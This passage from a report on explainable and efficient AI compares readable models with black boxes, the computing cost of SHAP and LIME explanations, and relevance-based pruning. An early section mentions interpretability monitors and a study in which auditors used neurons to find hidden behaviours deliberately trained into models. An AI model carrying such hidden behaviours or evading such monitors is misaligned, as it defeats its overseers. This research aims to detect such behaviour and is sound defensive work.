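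Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding the mechanisms themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading neurons directly because of an unrepresentative early example, the image classifier InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If this holds for the largest language models, a full account may be closer than Anthropic's change of priorities suggests. But Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "easily interpretable", which is again a question of how to measure quality.

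Anthropic's decision conflicts with Moshkovitz and colleagues' position less than it may seem to. The team has put less emphasis on a complete theory of how networks work. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for clear goals and tests, but they exempt research that mainly aims to understand networks scientifically. A monitor has the clear goal of catching misbehaviour, and researchers can test it on models in which they have planted misbehaviour.

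Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that examining individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours deliberately added to models through extra training. This kind of test combines a known answer with a realistic task. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

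If detection is all that matters, a developer with enough labelled examples should choose the classifier, even if it explains nothing. Success on a task can show that a tool is useful without showing that anyone understands the model better. That may be enough for a safety team that needs to catch a dangerous action, but not for a refused applicant with a legal right to an explanation, who needs to understand the decision.

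## What efficiency means, and whether simple models are less accurate

The Dresden centre promised AI that is efficient as well as explainable. A very simple model could be both, because a person can read it and it can run on a cheap chip. Many researchers believe such models make more mistakes than black boxes, but the evidence varies from task to task.

### Five kinds of efficiency

Research agendas use "efficient" for at least five different things.

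| Kind | What it measures | What it means for a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity per prediction | The power bill for scoring applications |
| Memory | Space the model takes up when it runs | Whether the model fits on a branch's computer |
| Speed | Time per prediction | How long an applicant waits |
| Training data | Labelled examples the model needs | How many past loans the bank has to collect |
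| User's time | Time people spend entering data and reading results | How long a loan officer spends on each case |

Energy is only part of a model's environmental impact. Rojahn and Grum (2025), in *Green AI*, reviewed 103 studies and want developers to report carbon, water and hardware materials as well as energy. Cloud companies' own figures often leave out water and supply chains.

A faster system may use just as much energy. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, had various models sort public comments on Germany's search for a nuclear waste site into 14 topics. They ran some of the tests on Capella, a computer at TU Dresden. Adding graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large neural networks, made the language models faster but saved no energy. On Capella, the energy in watt-hours was roughly:

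energy ≈ (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds

Four GPUs therefore use 0.46 watt-hours a second and one uses 0.19, so four save energy only if they finish the job more than 2.4 times as fast. In the same experiment, the simple models used far less energy than the language models but needed training on 189 labelled comments, while the language models needed none.

Saving memory does not always save time. If a developer sets 90% of a network's weights to zero, the file only has to store the remaining weights and their positions. But ordinary software multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, and a GPU takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. The network runs faster only if the software or the chip can skip the zeros, or if the developer removes whole neurons so that the blocks shrink.

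An explanation that requires almost no computation can take a person a long time to read. A model with 40 inputs might show each input's effect in a chart. At half a minute per chart, a loan officer would need 20 minutes for a single case.

### A model small enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin gives an example of a model that does well on almost every kind of efficiency. It predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these rules applies:

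- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

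Comparisons with COMPAS are weak evidence that simple models are as accurate as complex ones, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if the company published it. Better evidence comes from studies Rudin cites in which interpretable and standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by looking for the list with the lowest value of:

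share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ is the accuracy the developer is willing to give up to remove one rule. If λ is 0.01, a list of five rules that gets 30 per cent of cases wrong has a value of 0.35, which is better than the 0.40 for a list of 20 rules that gets 20 per cent wrong.

Checking every possible list would take far too long. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and needed less than a minute for the Florida data. Other searches of this kind are often slower. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train. A model that needs little computation to run can therefore take a long time to build, especially if experts also have to choose its inputs.

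### The argument that explainability costs accuracy

DARPA planned its programme around a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which Gunning and Aha called an "inherent tension". Their graph of the trade-off showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. They called the graph "notional", and it was not based on data.

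One logical argument for the trade-off is that a large enough network can compute anything a three-rule list can, so the best possible network can't do worse than the best list on the training data. But this doesn't show how large the difference is. It is also weak evidence about new cases, where a flexible model may do worse because it has learned chance patterns in the training data.

Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. DARPA's graph of it has no units on its axes, and it is unclear which algorithms anyone would compare to produce it. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018 would be unfair. Rudin's main objection is that the graph seems to be based on a fixed dataset, whereas in practice developers look at a model's results, correct the data and train again. A readable model makes those corrections easier.

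Rudin saw this in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and abandon false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. The team's most accurate models were simple ones with meaningful inputs. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition and told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models performed just as well as the black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

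These examples show that simple models need not be less accurate, but they come from a committed advocate and all involve tabular data with meaningful columns.

DARPA had moderated its view by the time the programme ended in 2021. It still saw a natural tension between explainability and performance, but reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations gives it additional feedback, which can lead it to represent its data in more useful ways. DARPA cautioned that this may not happen in every case.

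An experiment in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives this idea limited support. It tested a model that produces Shapley values along with each prediction. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model scored 0.848, the same as a similar model that did not produce explanations. The redesigned network scored 0.837 without training on explanations, so that training made up for the accuracy lost in the redesign but brought no further gain. The best model in the comparison, TabPFN v2, scored 0.872. A model that outputs Shapley values is also still a black box, because nobody can read how it arrives at them.

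### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models are common. For any dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best model's error:

error(model) ≤ error(best model) + ε

The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, and Rudin's earlier paper argue as follows:

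1. Data are limited, so many different models may fit them almost equally well.
2. If there are enough of these models, they include some complicated model together with everything sufficiently similar to it.
3. Simple models can closely approximate many complicated ones, so there is probably a simple model in that group.
4. That simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one.

Suppose a bank tests its best model on 2,000 past loans, and the model predicts 80 per cent of the outcomes correctly. A test of that size measures accuracy only to within about 1.8 percentage points, so a readable model that scores 79 per cent may be just as accurate.

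The second step is the weak point, because nobody knows in advance how large the set is for a particular problem. The set is likely to be large for loans, because repayment depends partly on illness, divorce and luck, which no application form records. Even the best model therefore makes many mistakes, and other models can easily match it. The argument is less convincing when the input almost determines the answer, as a clear photograph of a cat does. Even when a good simple model exists, finding it may require a difficult search like the one CORELS performs.

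Two models in a large Rashomon set can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals, so an applicant may be refused only because the bank happened to choose one model over the other. Rudin nevertheless sees the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model they find easiest to understand. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that people can search the set for the fairest model, and so check a company's claim that a fairer model would be less accurate.

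### Comparisons on tables of data

Most of the evidence comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column a named quantity such as income. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed years earlier that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones.

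Additive models are the strongest readable competitors today. They compute a separate amount for each input and add these up to get a score, so a person can look at one curve that shows how the score changes with income, another for debt, and so on. Some versions also include charts for pairs of inputs. One of these is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small decision trees.

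In the earlier loan example, separate curves cannot reproduce the bank's eight scores, because low income and high debt together add an extra 0.10, as do high debt and a short history. An additive model with charts for these two pairs reproduces every score. For the applicant, it would calculate 0.30 + 0.20 for income + 0.10 for debt + 0 for history + 0.10 + 0.10 for the pairs = 0.80. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when outcomes depend mainly on combinations of many inputs.

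In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Results are less favourable in *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of methods for tabular data. Its Elo ratings, a system from chess, depend on how often one method beats another. The times below are in seconds per 1,000 rows.

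| Method | Readable? | Rating | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | No | 1569 | 6,565 | 10.26 |
| CatBoost, default settings | No | 1432 | 6.83 | 0.08 |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Yes | 1292 | 1,332 | 0.20 |
| EBM, default settings | Yes | 1202 | 4.67 | 0.04 |

"Tuned and combined" means the researchers searched for good settings and averaged several versions of the model. RealMLP, a neural network, leads the best EBM by 277 points, so under the standard Elo formula it should beat the EBM on about 83 per cent of datasets. The EBM made predictions about 50 times faster than RealMLP. But CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a higher rating than the best EBM and was quicker to train and run, so choosing a readable model does not guarantee the best speed.

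The most accurate methods have since improved. They are now mostly tabular foundation models, networks that developers train once on a very large number of tables. Given a new table, such a network reads the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. These models hold the top places in the October 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), where a tuned and combined version of XGBoost, another decision-tree method, is 36th of 99. XGBoost had a much higher rating than EBM in 2025, so the gap between EBM and the leaders has probably grown.

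Ratings show how often a method wins, but a win may be too small to matter. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured the size of the differences. They trained ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack, and timed the models on the records of 88,413 people.

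| Model | AUC | Time to score 88,413 people |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL (tabular foundation model) | 0.8440 | 1,153.8 seconds |
| CatBoost | 0.8439 | Not given |
| EBM | 0.8430 | 0.1 seconds |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.8405 | Not given |
| TabPFN v2 (tabular foundation model) | 0.8395 | 642.5 seconds |

EBM scored within 0.001 of the best model and ran more than 10,000 times faster. Bin Tareaf and colleagues did not report energy use, but EBM almost certainly used far less, given the large difference in running time.

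The choice of inputs mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.89, partly because their data included two inputs showing that doctors had already found heart disease, including a diagnosis of angina. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly ten times the difference between the best and worst models. This supports Rudin's view that developers gain more from examining their data than from using a more complicated model.

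Readability was less of an advantage for fairness. At the chosen threshold, EBM detected heart attacks in men more often than in women, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Editing its curves and adjusting the starting score for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point. Setting a different threshold for each sex reduced it to 1.3 points, and this also worked for XGBoost, a black box. However, EBM did show how sex affected the score, including in combination with age and smoking.

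Very simple models can do much worse on other tables. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives every category equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.476, a decision tree 0.844 and XGBoost 0.942. Since nobody can predict the gap reliably, a developer has to measure it. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task.

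These comparisons count EBM as readable, which is debatable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that EBM's charts for pairs of inputs are often too irregular for experts to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative limits each chart to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. Its accuracy also depended on how many charts a person had to inspect, so even among readable models there can be a trade-off between accuracy and the user's time.

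### Where the argument for simple models stops

Each column in a table already means something, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Moving a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly all of its pixels but not what it shows. A short list of rules about pixels would therefore be useless. A model has to learn features such as edges, wings and faces, and neural networks are the best way known to do that.

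Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate for images, but argues that its networks can be made partly readable. One design compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though harder to train. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, so they explain it more faithfully than a heatmap that another method produces afterwards. But an ordinary neural network still determines what counts as similar, and a reader can't tell whether two heads matched because of their colour, their shape or the lighting.

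Simple models can still compete at sorting text documents into categories. In Zschache and Hartwig's test on the nuclear waste comments, the model that used the least energy was a weighted sum, and it was more accurate than several language models. It was not very readable, because its inputs were sequences of two or three letters. The most accurate model was also a weighted sum, but a network with 278 million weights had calculated its inputs, so people could read the sum without knowing what the numbers in it meant.

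On four other collections of texts, at least one language model beat the best simple model. For news articles, the language model Llama 3.1 70B was right 88 per cent of the time and the best weighted sum 83 per cent, but Llama used about 16,000 times as much energy (34.15 watt-hours against 0.0021). This ratio is approximate because the measuring tool is imprecise for very short tasks. The language models also date from January 2025 or earlier and had no examples to learn from, so current ones would probably have a larger lead.

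Sorting texts is an unusually easy case because the answer is one of a few categories. Nobody has built a readable model that can hold a conversation, translate a contract or write software nearly as well as a large language model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* recommends interpretable models by default for many high-stakes decisions, but allows exceptions when there is no practical way to build one, when nobody needs a reason for the decision, or when the black box makes no mistakes. A bank may need a language model to answer applicants' letters, but it can still use a readable model to decide on their loans.

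## What an explanation costs to compute

Explaining a black-box model's prediction can take far more time and energy than making it, because most post-hoc methods change the input and rerun the model, often thousands of times. If the model is a short list of rules, a person can understand the result by reading the rules, without running the model again.

### How the number of runs grows

The exact Shapley values for the three inputs in the loan example took 2³ = 8 runs of the model. Each extra input doubles the number of runs, so ten inputs take 1,024 and thirty take about 1.07 billion. At a thousandth of a second per run, one explanation with thirty inputs would take more than 12 days. A bank that averaged over 100 reference customers instead of using one typical customer could need up to 100 times as many runs.

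LIME's cost does not explode in this way, because the user chooses how many altered copies to try. A common setting is 5,000.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), a study of explanation methods in business research, LIME took about 0.1 seconds per explanation. SHAP, the software based on Lundberg and Lee's work on Shapley values, took about 30 seconds, and about 90 seconds for a set of more accurate models. Building all the models took 7.5 days, and computing the SHAP explanations took 27.6 days, even though the researchers used only 100 test cases per model.

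### Which models allow an exact answer

Some models have a structure that makes listing every combination unnecessary. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out which ones in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*. They call a calculation tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The intractable cases are #P-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as a large class of counting problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

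Their main theorem assumes that the inputs are independent, so that, for example, knowing someone's income reveals nothing about their debt. Computing Shapley values is then tractable exactly when computing the model's average output is. One direction is easy to prove because Shapley values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average.

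The other direction relies on the Shapley formula giving the same weight to all sets of the same size, so only the total for each size matters. In the loan example, income adds 0.20 when neither of the other inputs is present, a total of 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 across the two cases where one is, and 0.30 when both are. These three totals are enough to calculate its Shapley value. With thirty inputs, each value depends on 30 such totals instead of more than 500 million sets.

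Averages reveal these totals. Suppose debt and history each take the applicant's value with probability q and the typical customer's value otherwise. Then income adds, on average:

(1 − q)² × 0.20 + q(1 − q) × 0.50 + q² × 0.30

The average is 0.20 when q is 0, 0.25 when q is 0.5 and 0.30 when q is 1. These three averages are enough to solve for the three totals. The remaining question is whether the averages are easy to compute.

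The average score of a decision tree is quick to compute, even with 10,000 end points. It is the score at each end point multiplied by the probability of reaching it, added up over all end points. The average of a sum of trees is the sum of their averages, so that is quick too. Surprisingly, the average is hard to compute for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing this average is #P-hard even if every combination of inputs is equally likely.

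| Model | If inputs are independent | If probabilities come from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Decision trees, random forests and other sums of trees | Polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Logistic regression, explaining the probability | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Neural networks with S-shaped neuron functions | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Hardness describes how the computation grows in the worst case, so a logistic regression with three inputs is still easy to explain. For a larger model, a bank can explain the weighted sum, which is linear, before the logistic curve converts it to a probability. Boosted trees that output a probability usually pass their total through the same curve, so the bank can explain that total instead.

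The last column is the more serious obstacle, because real inputs are rarely independent. If the bank takes the links between inputs from its own records, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for a model that outputs one of its inputs unchanged. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that nobody can repair TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for trees, to give exact values quickly in this setting. A developer has to either ignore the links or accept an approximate answer.

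### Sampling some of the combinations

One way to save time is to try only some of the orders in which inputs could be added. As Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) note in *Selective Explanations*, m random orders of d inputs take md + 1 runs. With 30 inputs, 12 orders take 361 runs instead of more than a billion.

Sampling the orders introduces random error. Income adds 0.20 in three of the six possible orders and 0.30 in the other three, so an estimate from a single order misses the true value of 0.25 by 0.05. Averaging 25 random orders reduces the typical error to 0.01, and halving that error takes four times as many orders.

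Pairing each order with its reverse often works better. Income adds 0.20 in the order "income, debt, history" and 0.30 in the reverse order, for an average of 0.25. Every such pair in this example gives all three Shapley values exactly, because the model has no joint effects among more than two inputs. In most models a pair doesn't give exact values, but the errors from its two orders still partly cancel.

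LIME also samples at random. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) warn in *Green LIME* that an input can count in favour of a prediction in one run and against it in the next. A refused applicant who asked twice could get contradictory reasons. The bank could make the software reuse the same random numbers, but that would only hide the inconsistency.

### Working backwards through a network

Explaining a neural network can take much less computation. In training, a backward pass through the network calculates how each weight affects the error. A similar pass calculates the gradient for all the inputs at once. LRP also needs only one pass, while Integrated Gradients typically needs about 50.

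The result is not a set of Shapley values, though, and gradient rankings did worse than chance in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. A backward pass also needs the network's weights. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that most commercial language models are available only through an online interface, which does not provide the weights. The paper also considers SHAP and LIME impractical for language models except for a handful of cases, so customers may be unable to use either gradients or these two methods.

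### Training a network to explain

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained a second network to produce Shapley values in one pass. Computing thousands of true Shapley values for it to imitate would have defeated the purpose, so they used this procedure:

1. Pick a random case and a random set of its inputs.
2. Measure how far the model's output moves from its baseline when only those inputs are known.
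3. Add up the scores the second network gives to those inputs.
4. Adjust the second network to bring the sum closer to the measured change.

In the loan example, the measured change for income and debt together is 0.40, but their Shapley values add up to 0.45. No three scores can match the measured change for every set. The Shapley values are the best compromise if the sets appear with the right frequencies and the scores must add up to the full change of 0.50.

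On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Sampling feature orders so that their errors cancel needed 200 to 500 runs. Jethani and colleagues also timed the methods on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

| Method | Minutes to explain 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | Minutes to explain 1,000 Imagenette images | Minutes of training first |
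|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 453.69 | 1,089.50 | None |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.92 | None |
| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.30 | None |
| FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 | 693.57 and 146.49 |

FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP, including training, once it has explained about 1,500 CIFAR-10 images or 135 Imagenette images. To take less total time than GradCAM, it must explain roughly 2 million CIFAR-10 images or 560,000 Imagenette images. The training is worthwhile for someone who wants Shapley values for many inputs, but hardly for someone who would accept a gradient method and only wants speed. A bank that updates its model would probably have to retrain the explainer too.

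The effect on accuracy was mixed. When the researchers removed the parts of each picture that a method ranked highest, classification suffered most with FastSHAP, which is the desired result. When they kept only those parts, a slower version of Kernel SHAP did better, with an average accuracy of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 against 0.78 for FastSHAP. They could not compare the scores with true Shapley values, which would have taken too long to compute for images.

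Trained explainers also make individual mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which a language model rated a pizza review as negative, and the explainer missed the words "not amazing" and wrongly picked out "Better than". They therefore built a second check. One version trains 20 explainers from different random starting points and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Another trains a model to predict the explainer's error. When the check flags a case, the system takes a weighted average of the quick explanation and a sampled one, using weights learned from earlier cases.

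For restaurant reviews, the half of the explanations that the check rated most reliable had an average squared error below 0.07, compared with 0.11 for all of them. Each flagged case still takes many runs: 1,201 for a 100-word review if the system samples 12 orders. If one case in five were flagged, the average would be about 240 runs, far fewer than if the system sampled every time.

*Rule of Thumb* proposes another method that does most of its computation at the start. When a language model predicted the outcomes of court cases, the method explained all 101 cases in no more time than the seven fastest SHAP explanations took.

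### Green LIME and approximate arithmetic

LIME wastes many of its model runs on altered copies so far from the original that they barely affect the result. Stadler and colleagues choose the copies with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for finding the most informative measurements. With one input variable, the best design has two points, one on each side of the original, far enough apart to reveal the slope but close enough to still describe the neighbourhood. The method then adds copies scattered slightly around these points, because running the model twice on the same input would reveal nothing new.

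In a test on a curve with a single input, the original LIME and the new version each explained 11 points 100 times, using ten samples per explanation. The new version's average error was between 0.02 and 21 per cent lower at ten of the points. At the remaining point, on the edge of the data, its error was 35 per cent higher.

The name "green" overstates what this experiment shows. Both versions ran the model equally often, so the test shows somewhat better explanations from the same number of runs. It does not show that ten well-chosen copies can replace 5,000 random ones, which would greatly reduce computation, and nobody measured electricity use. Stadler and colleagues also set the size of the neighbourhood with a procedure that runs LIME many times, and they concede that this would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of computation to run. The idea is sensible, but it needs a test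 on a model with dozens of inputs.

*ApproXAI* (Siddique, Khalil and Hoque, 2025) reduces the power each multiplication uses, rather than the number of runs. The system uses circuits that multiply approximately, with up to 11 levels of precision, and an optimisation program chooses the level. It was applied to Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and a third method that fits a simpler model to a network. Power consumption fell by nearly half on ordinary processors, graphics chips and Google's specialised chips for neural networks. Running time hardly changed, so energy use also fell by roughly half. For one image classifier on Google's chip, for example, computing Shapley values for ten cases took 19.5 seconds instead of 19.2. However, the figures for Google's chip come from a simulated circuit and those for graphics chips from an estimate, so a real device might save less.

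It is harder to tell how much accuracy the explanations lost. In an example about malicious software, the method scored the importance of five moments in a program's operation. The highest score was 0.779 with one kind of arithmetic and 0.650 with the other. Siddique and colleagues report that the order stayed the same, but in their figures the two least important moments swapped places. That would rarely matter to an analyst looking for the main cause.

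The image results are less reassuring, because more precision did not reliably give a better picture. Precision level 1 did well, but the more precise level 2 suppressed important features and level 4 highlighted unwanted ones. Siddique and colleagues also report correlations between −0.005 and 0.025 for the heatmaps. Even the most precise level, which they describe as equal to ordinary arithmetic, reached only 0.025. Approximation alone therefore cannot explain the low correlations, and they cannot be used to measure how much accuracy is lost to approximation.

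### How much energy explanations use

Direct measurements are scarce. Saud (2025), in *Evaluating SHAP-based explanations for defect predictions In software engineering*, measured a system that predicts which parts of a program contain faults. SHAP explanations increased its energy use by 40.7 per cent, or 0.220 kilowatt-hours, about enough to boil two litres of water. In a separate test with 11 developers, the explanations raised the accuracy of their decisions by 10.6 percentage points. If larger tests confirm that gain, most companies would probably accept the extra electricity use.

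*The Cost of Understanding* (2023) compared the energy used by SHAP with that of another method for finding which inputs matter, which removes the least useful inputs step by step and retrains the model each time. SHAP tended to use less energy for a model that classifies brain tumours, with many runs below 25 watt-hours against about 30 for the alternative, but it used more for a model that finds objects in pictures. The tumour model was a random forest, for which SHAP has a fast algorithm, while the picture model needed the slower Kernel SHAP. Explanations can save energy if they replace a development step that uses more, but the study does not show how much energy they add to an ordinary prediction.

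Both studies used CodeCarbon, a program that estimates energy use from the computer's activity. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (2025) checked it against external meters and found that its estimates are roughly right but contain significant errors, which grow with the model's complexity. A difference as small as 25 versus 30 watt-hours is therefore uncertain.

For large language models, published measurements of how much computation explanation methods use are hard to find. The closest figures are for the chain of thought. According to Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, models that reason in writing produced an average of 543.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) per multiple-choice question on top of the usual 37.7. That is about 15 times as much text, which takes more energy to generate. But a model writes this text mainly to reach a better answer, so counting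 all of it as explanation would be misleading unless a developer switched the reasoning on only to have something to read.

### Explaining every output, a sample or only on request

The total cost depends on how many outputs need an explanation. If an explanation takes k runs of the model and the operator explains a share s of the predictions, total computation rises to:

1 + s × k

times the cost of the predictions alone. With 1,000 runs per explanation, explaining 1 per cent of predictions multiplies the total by 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.

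| Runs per explanation | 0.1% explained | 1% explained | All explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 50 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 51 | 5,001 |

Explaining a decision with 5,000 model runs can still be quick if the model is fast. In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart attack study, the EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, so 5,000 runs would take less than a hundredth of a second. The slowest model in the study, the tabular foundation model TabICL, would need about 65 seconds for the same 5,000 runs. Explaining a million decisions one after another with TabICL would take about two years.

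Explaining every output makes sense when explanations take almost no computation, as with a decision tree, and when someone will use each one. A developer looking for faults can explain just a sample. If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, 299 randomly chosen cases have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If each explanation takes 1,000 runs of the model, explaining all 299 adds about 30 per cent to the computation needed for a million predictions. The developer still has to recognise the fault, and should add cases from small groups that a random sample might miss, such as the asthma patients in the pneumonia example.

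Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using the model's uncertainty to choose which cases to explain. For a neural network, they run it 50 times with random neurons switched off and measure how much the outputs vary. LIME needs 5,000 runs per explanation, so the check takes 1 per cent as much computation. Checking every case and skipping the less certain half therefore takes 1 + 50 = 51 per cent of the computation needed to explain them all.

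The explanations that remained were usually more stable when the researchers added noise to the input. For random forests explained with SHAP, the average agreement (where 1 is perfect) between rankings before and after the noise rose from 0.821 to 0.937 on data about beans. For a neural network explained with LIME, it fell slightly on data about wine, from 0.747 to 0.725. Removing the top-ranked inputs changed the output less in uncertain cases, and Mikriukov and colleagues concluded that those explanations were less faithful. But if no input has a strong effect in an uncertain case, removing the top ones will change little even when the ranking is correct.

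A bank could not use this rule to decide which refused applicants get an explanation. The uncertain cases include many of the applicants most likely to have a good reason to object, and the law does not excuse a lender from explaining a refusal because its model's prediction was uncertain. The researchers' other suggestion, to use a method that needs little computation for the certain cases and a more intensive one for the rest, suits a bank better.

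Explaining only on request takes the least computation when few people ask, but TRR 318's hospital observations suggest that it favours those who are willing to speak up. The bank must also keep the applicant's data and the exact model version, or it may explain a different decision.

The type of explanation can matter more than the speed of the algorithm. To tell the refused applicant how much debt to pay off, the bank can test the midpoint between £18,000 and the typical £6,000, keep the half that contains its limit, and repeat. If the score falls steadily as debt rises, ten runs locate the limit to within about £12. Doing this for 1 per cent of applicants would raise total computation by 10 per cent, while doing it for all of them would multiply it by 11.

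## Using explanations to shrink models, and what shrinking does to explanations

Explanations usually increase the computing a system needs, but the scores behind some of them can also help reduce it. If a method scores how much each part of a network contributes to its outputs, a developer can delete the parts that contribute little and run a smaller model. The idea is decades old. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) cites a 1988 paper by Mozer and Smolensky on trimming networks "via relevance assessment".

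Developers mainly shrink networks by pruning, which removes parts, and quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits. For both, they need to know which weights matter. A weight's size is a poor guide because its contribution also depends on the activation it multiplies. A weight of 2 contributes nothing when the activation is 0, while a weight of 0.1 contributes 3 when the activation is 30.

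### How relevance passes back through a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes activations into account when it passes the output score back through the layers. Suppose neuron j has already received the relevance R_j. Each neuron i in the layer below contributed z_ij to it, which is i's activation multiplied by the weight that connects the two. LRP then passes back to neuron i:

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

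Here z_j is the sum of all the contributions to neuron j. If j has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the first receives 3/4 × 8 = 6 and the second 1/4 × 8 = 2. The total is still 8. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of what it receives from each.

*ECQx* (Becking, Dreyer and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to score single weights. In a layer where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next, a weight's relevance is the relevance that passes along its connection. An image network applies the same weight at many positions in the picture, so *ECQx* adds up the weight's relevance over all of them.

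The basic rule fails when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 8 splits into 240 and −232. The ε-rule reduces this problem by adding a small amount to the denominator. Adding 0.1 changes the shares to 120 and −116, but half of the relevance disappears. The αβ-rule divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. With the common values α = 2 and β = 1, the two inputs receive 16 and −8. Relevance scores for the same network can therefore differ greatly depending on the rule.

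### Pruning image networks

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, tested which rules work best for pruning. Most of them work at Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin. Their procedure needs no retraining:

1. Choose reference pictures, for example ten for each category the network has to recognise.
2. Use LRP to score every component for each picture. A component is a group of neurons or weights that work together, such as a filter that detects one visual pattern.
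3. Average each component's scores over the pictures.
4. Delete the components whose averages are closest to zero.

Deleting the most negative components first would be a mistake. When a picture shows a corgi next to a cat, the parts of the network that respond to the cat count against the answer "corgi", but those parts may be useful for other pictures.

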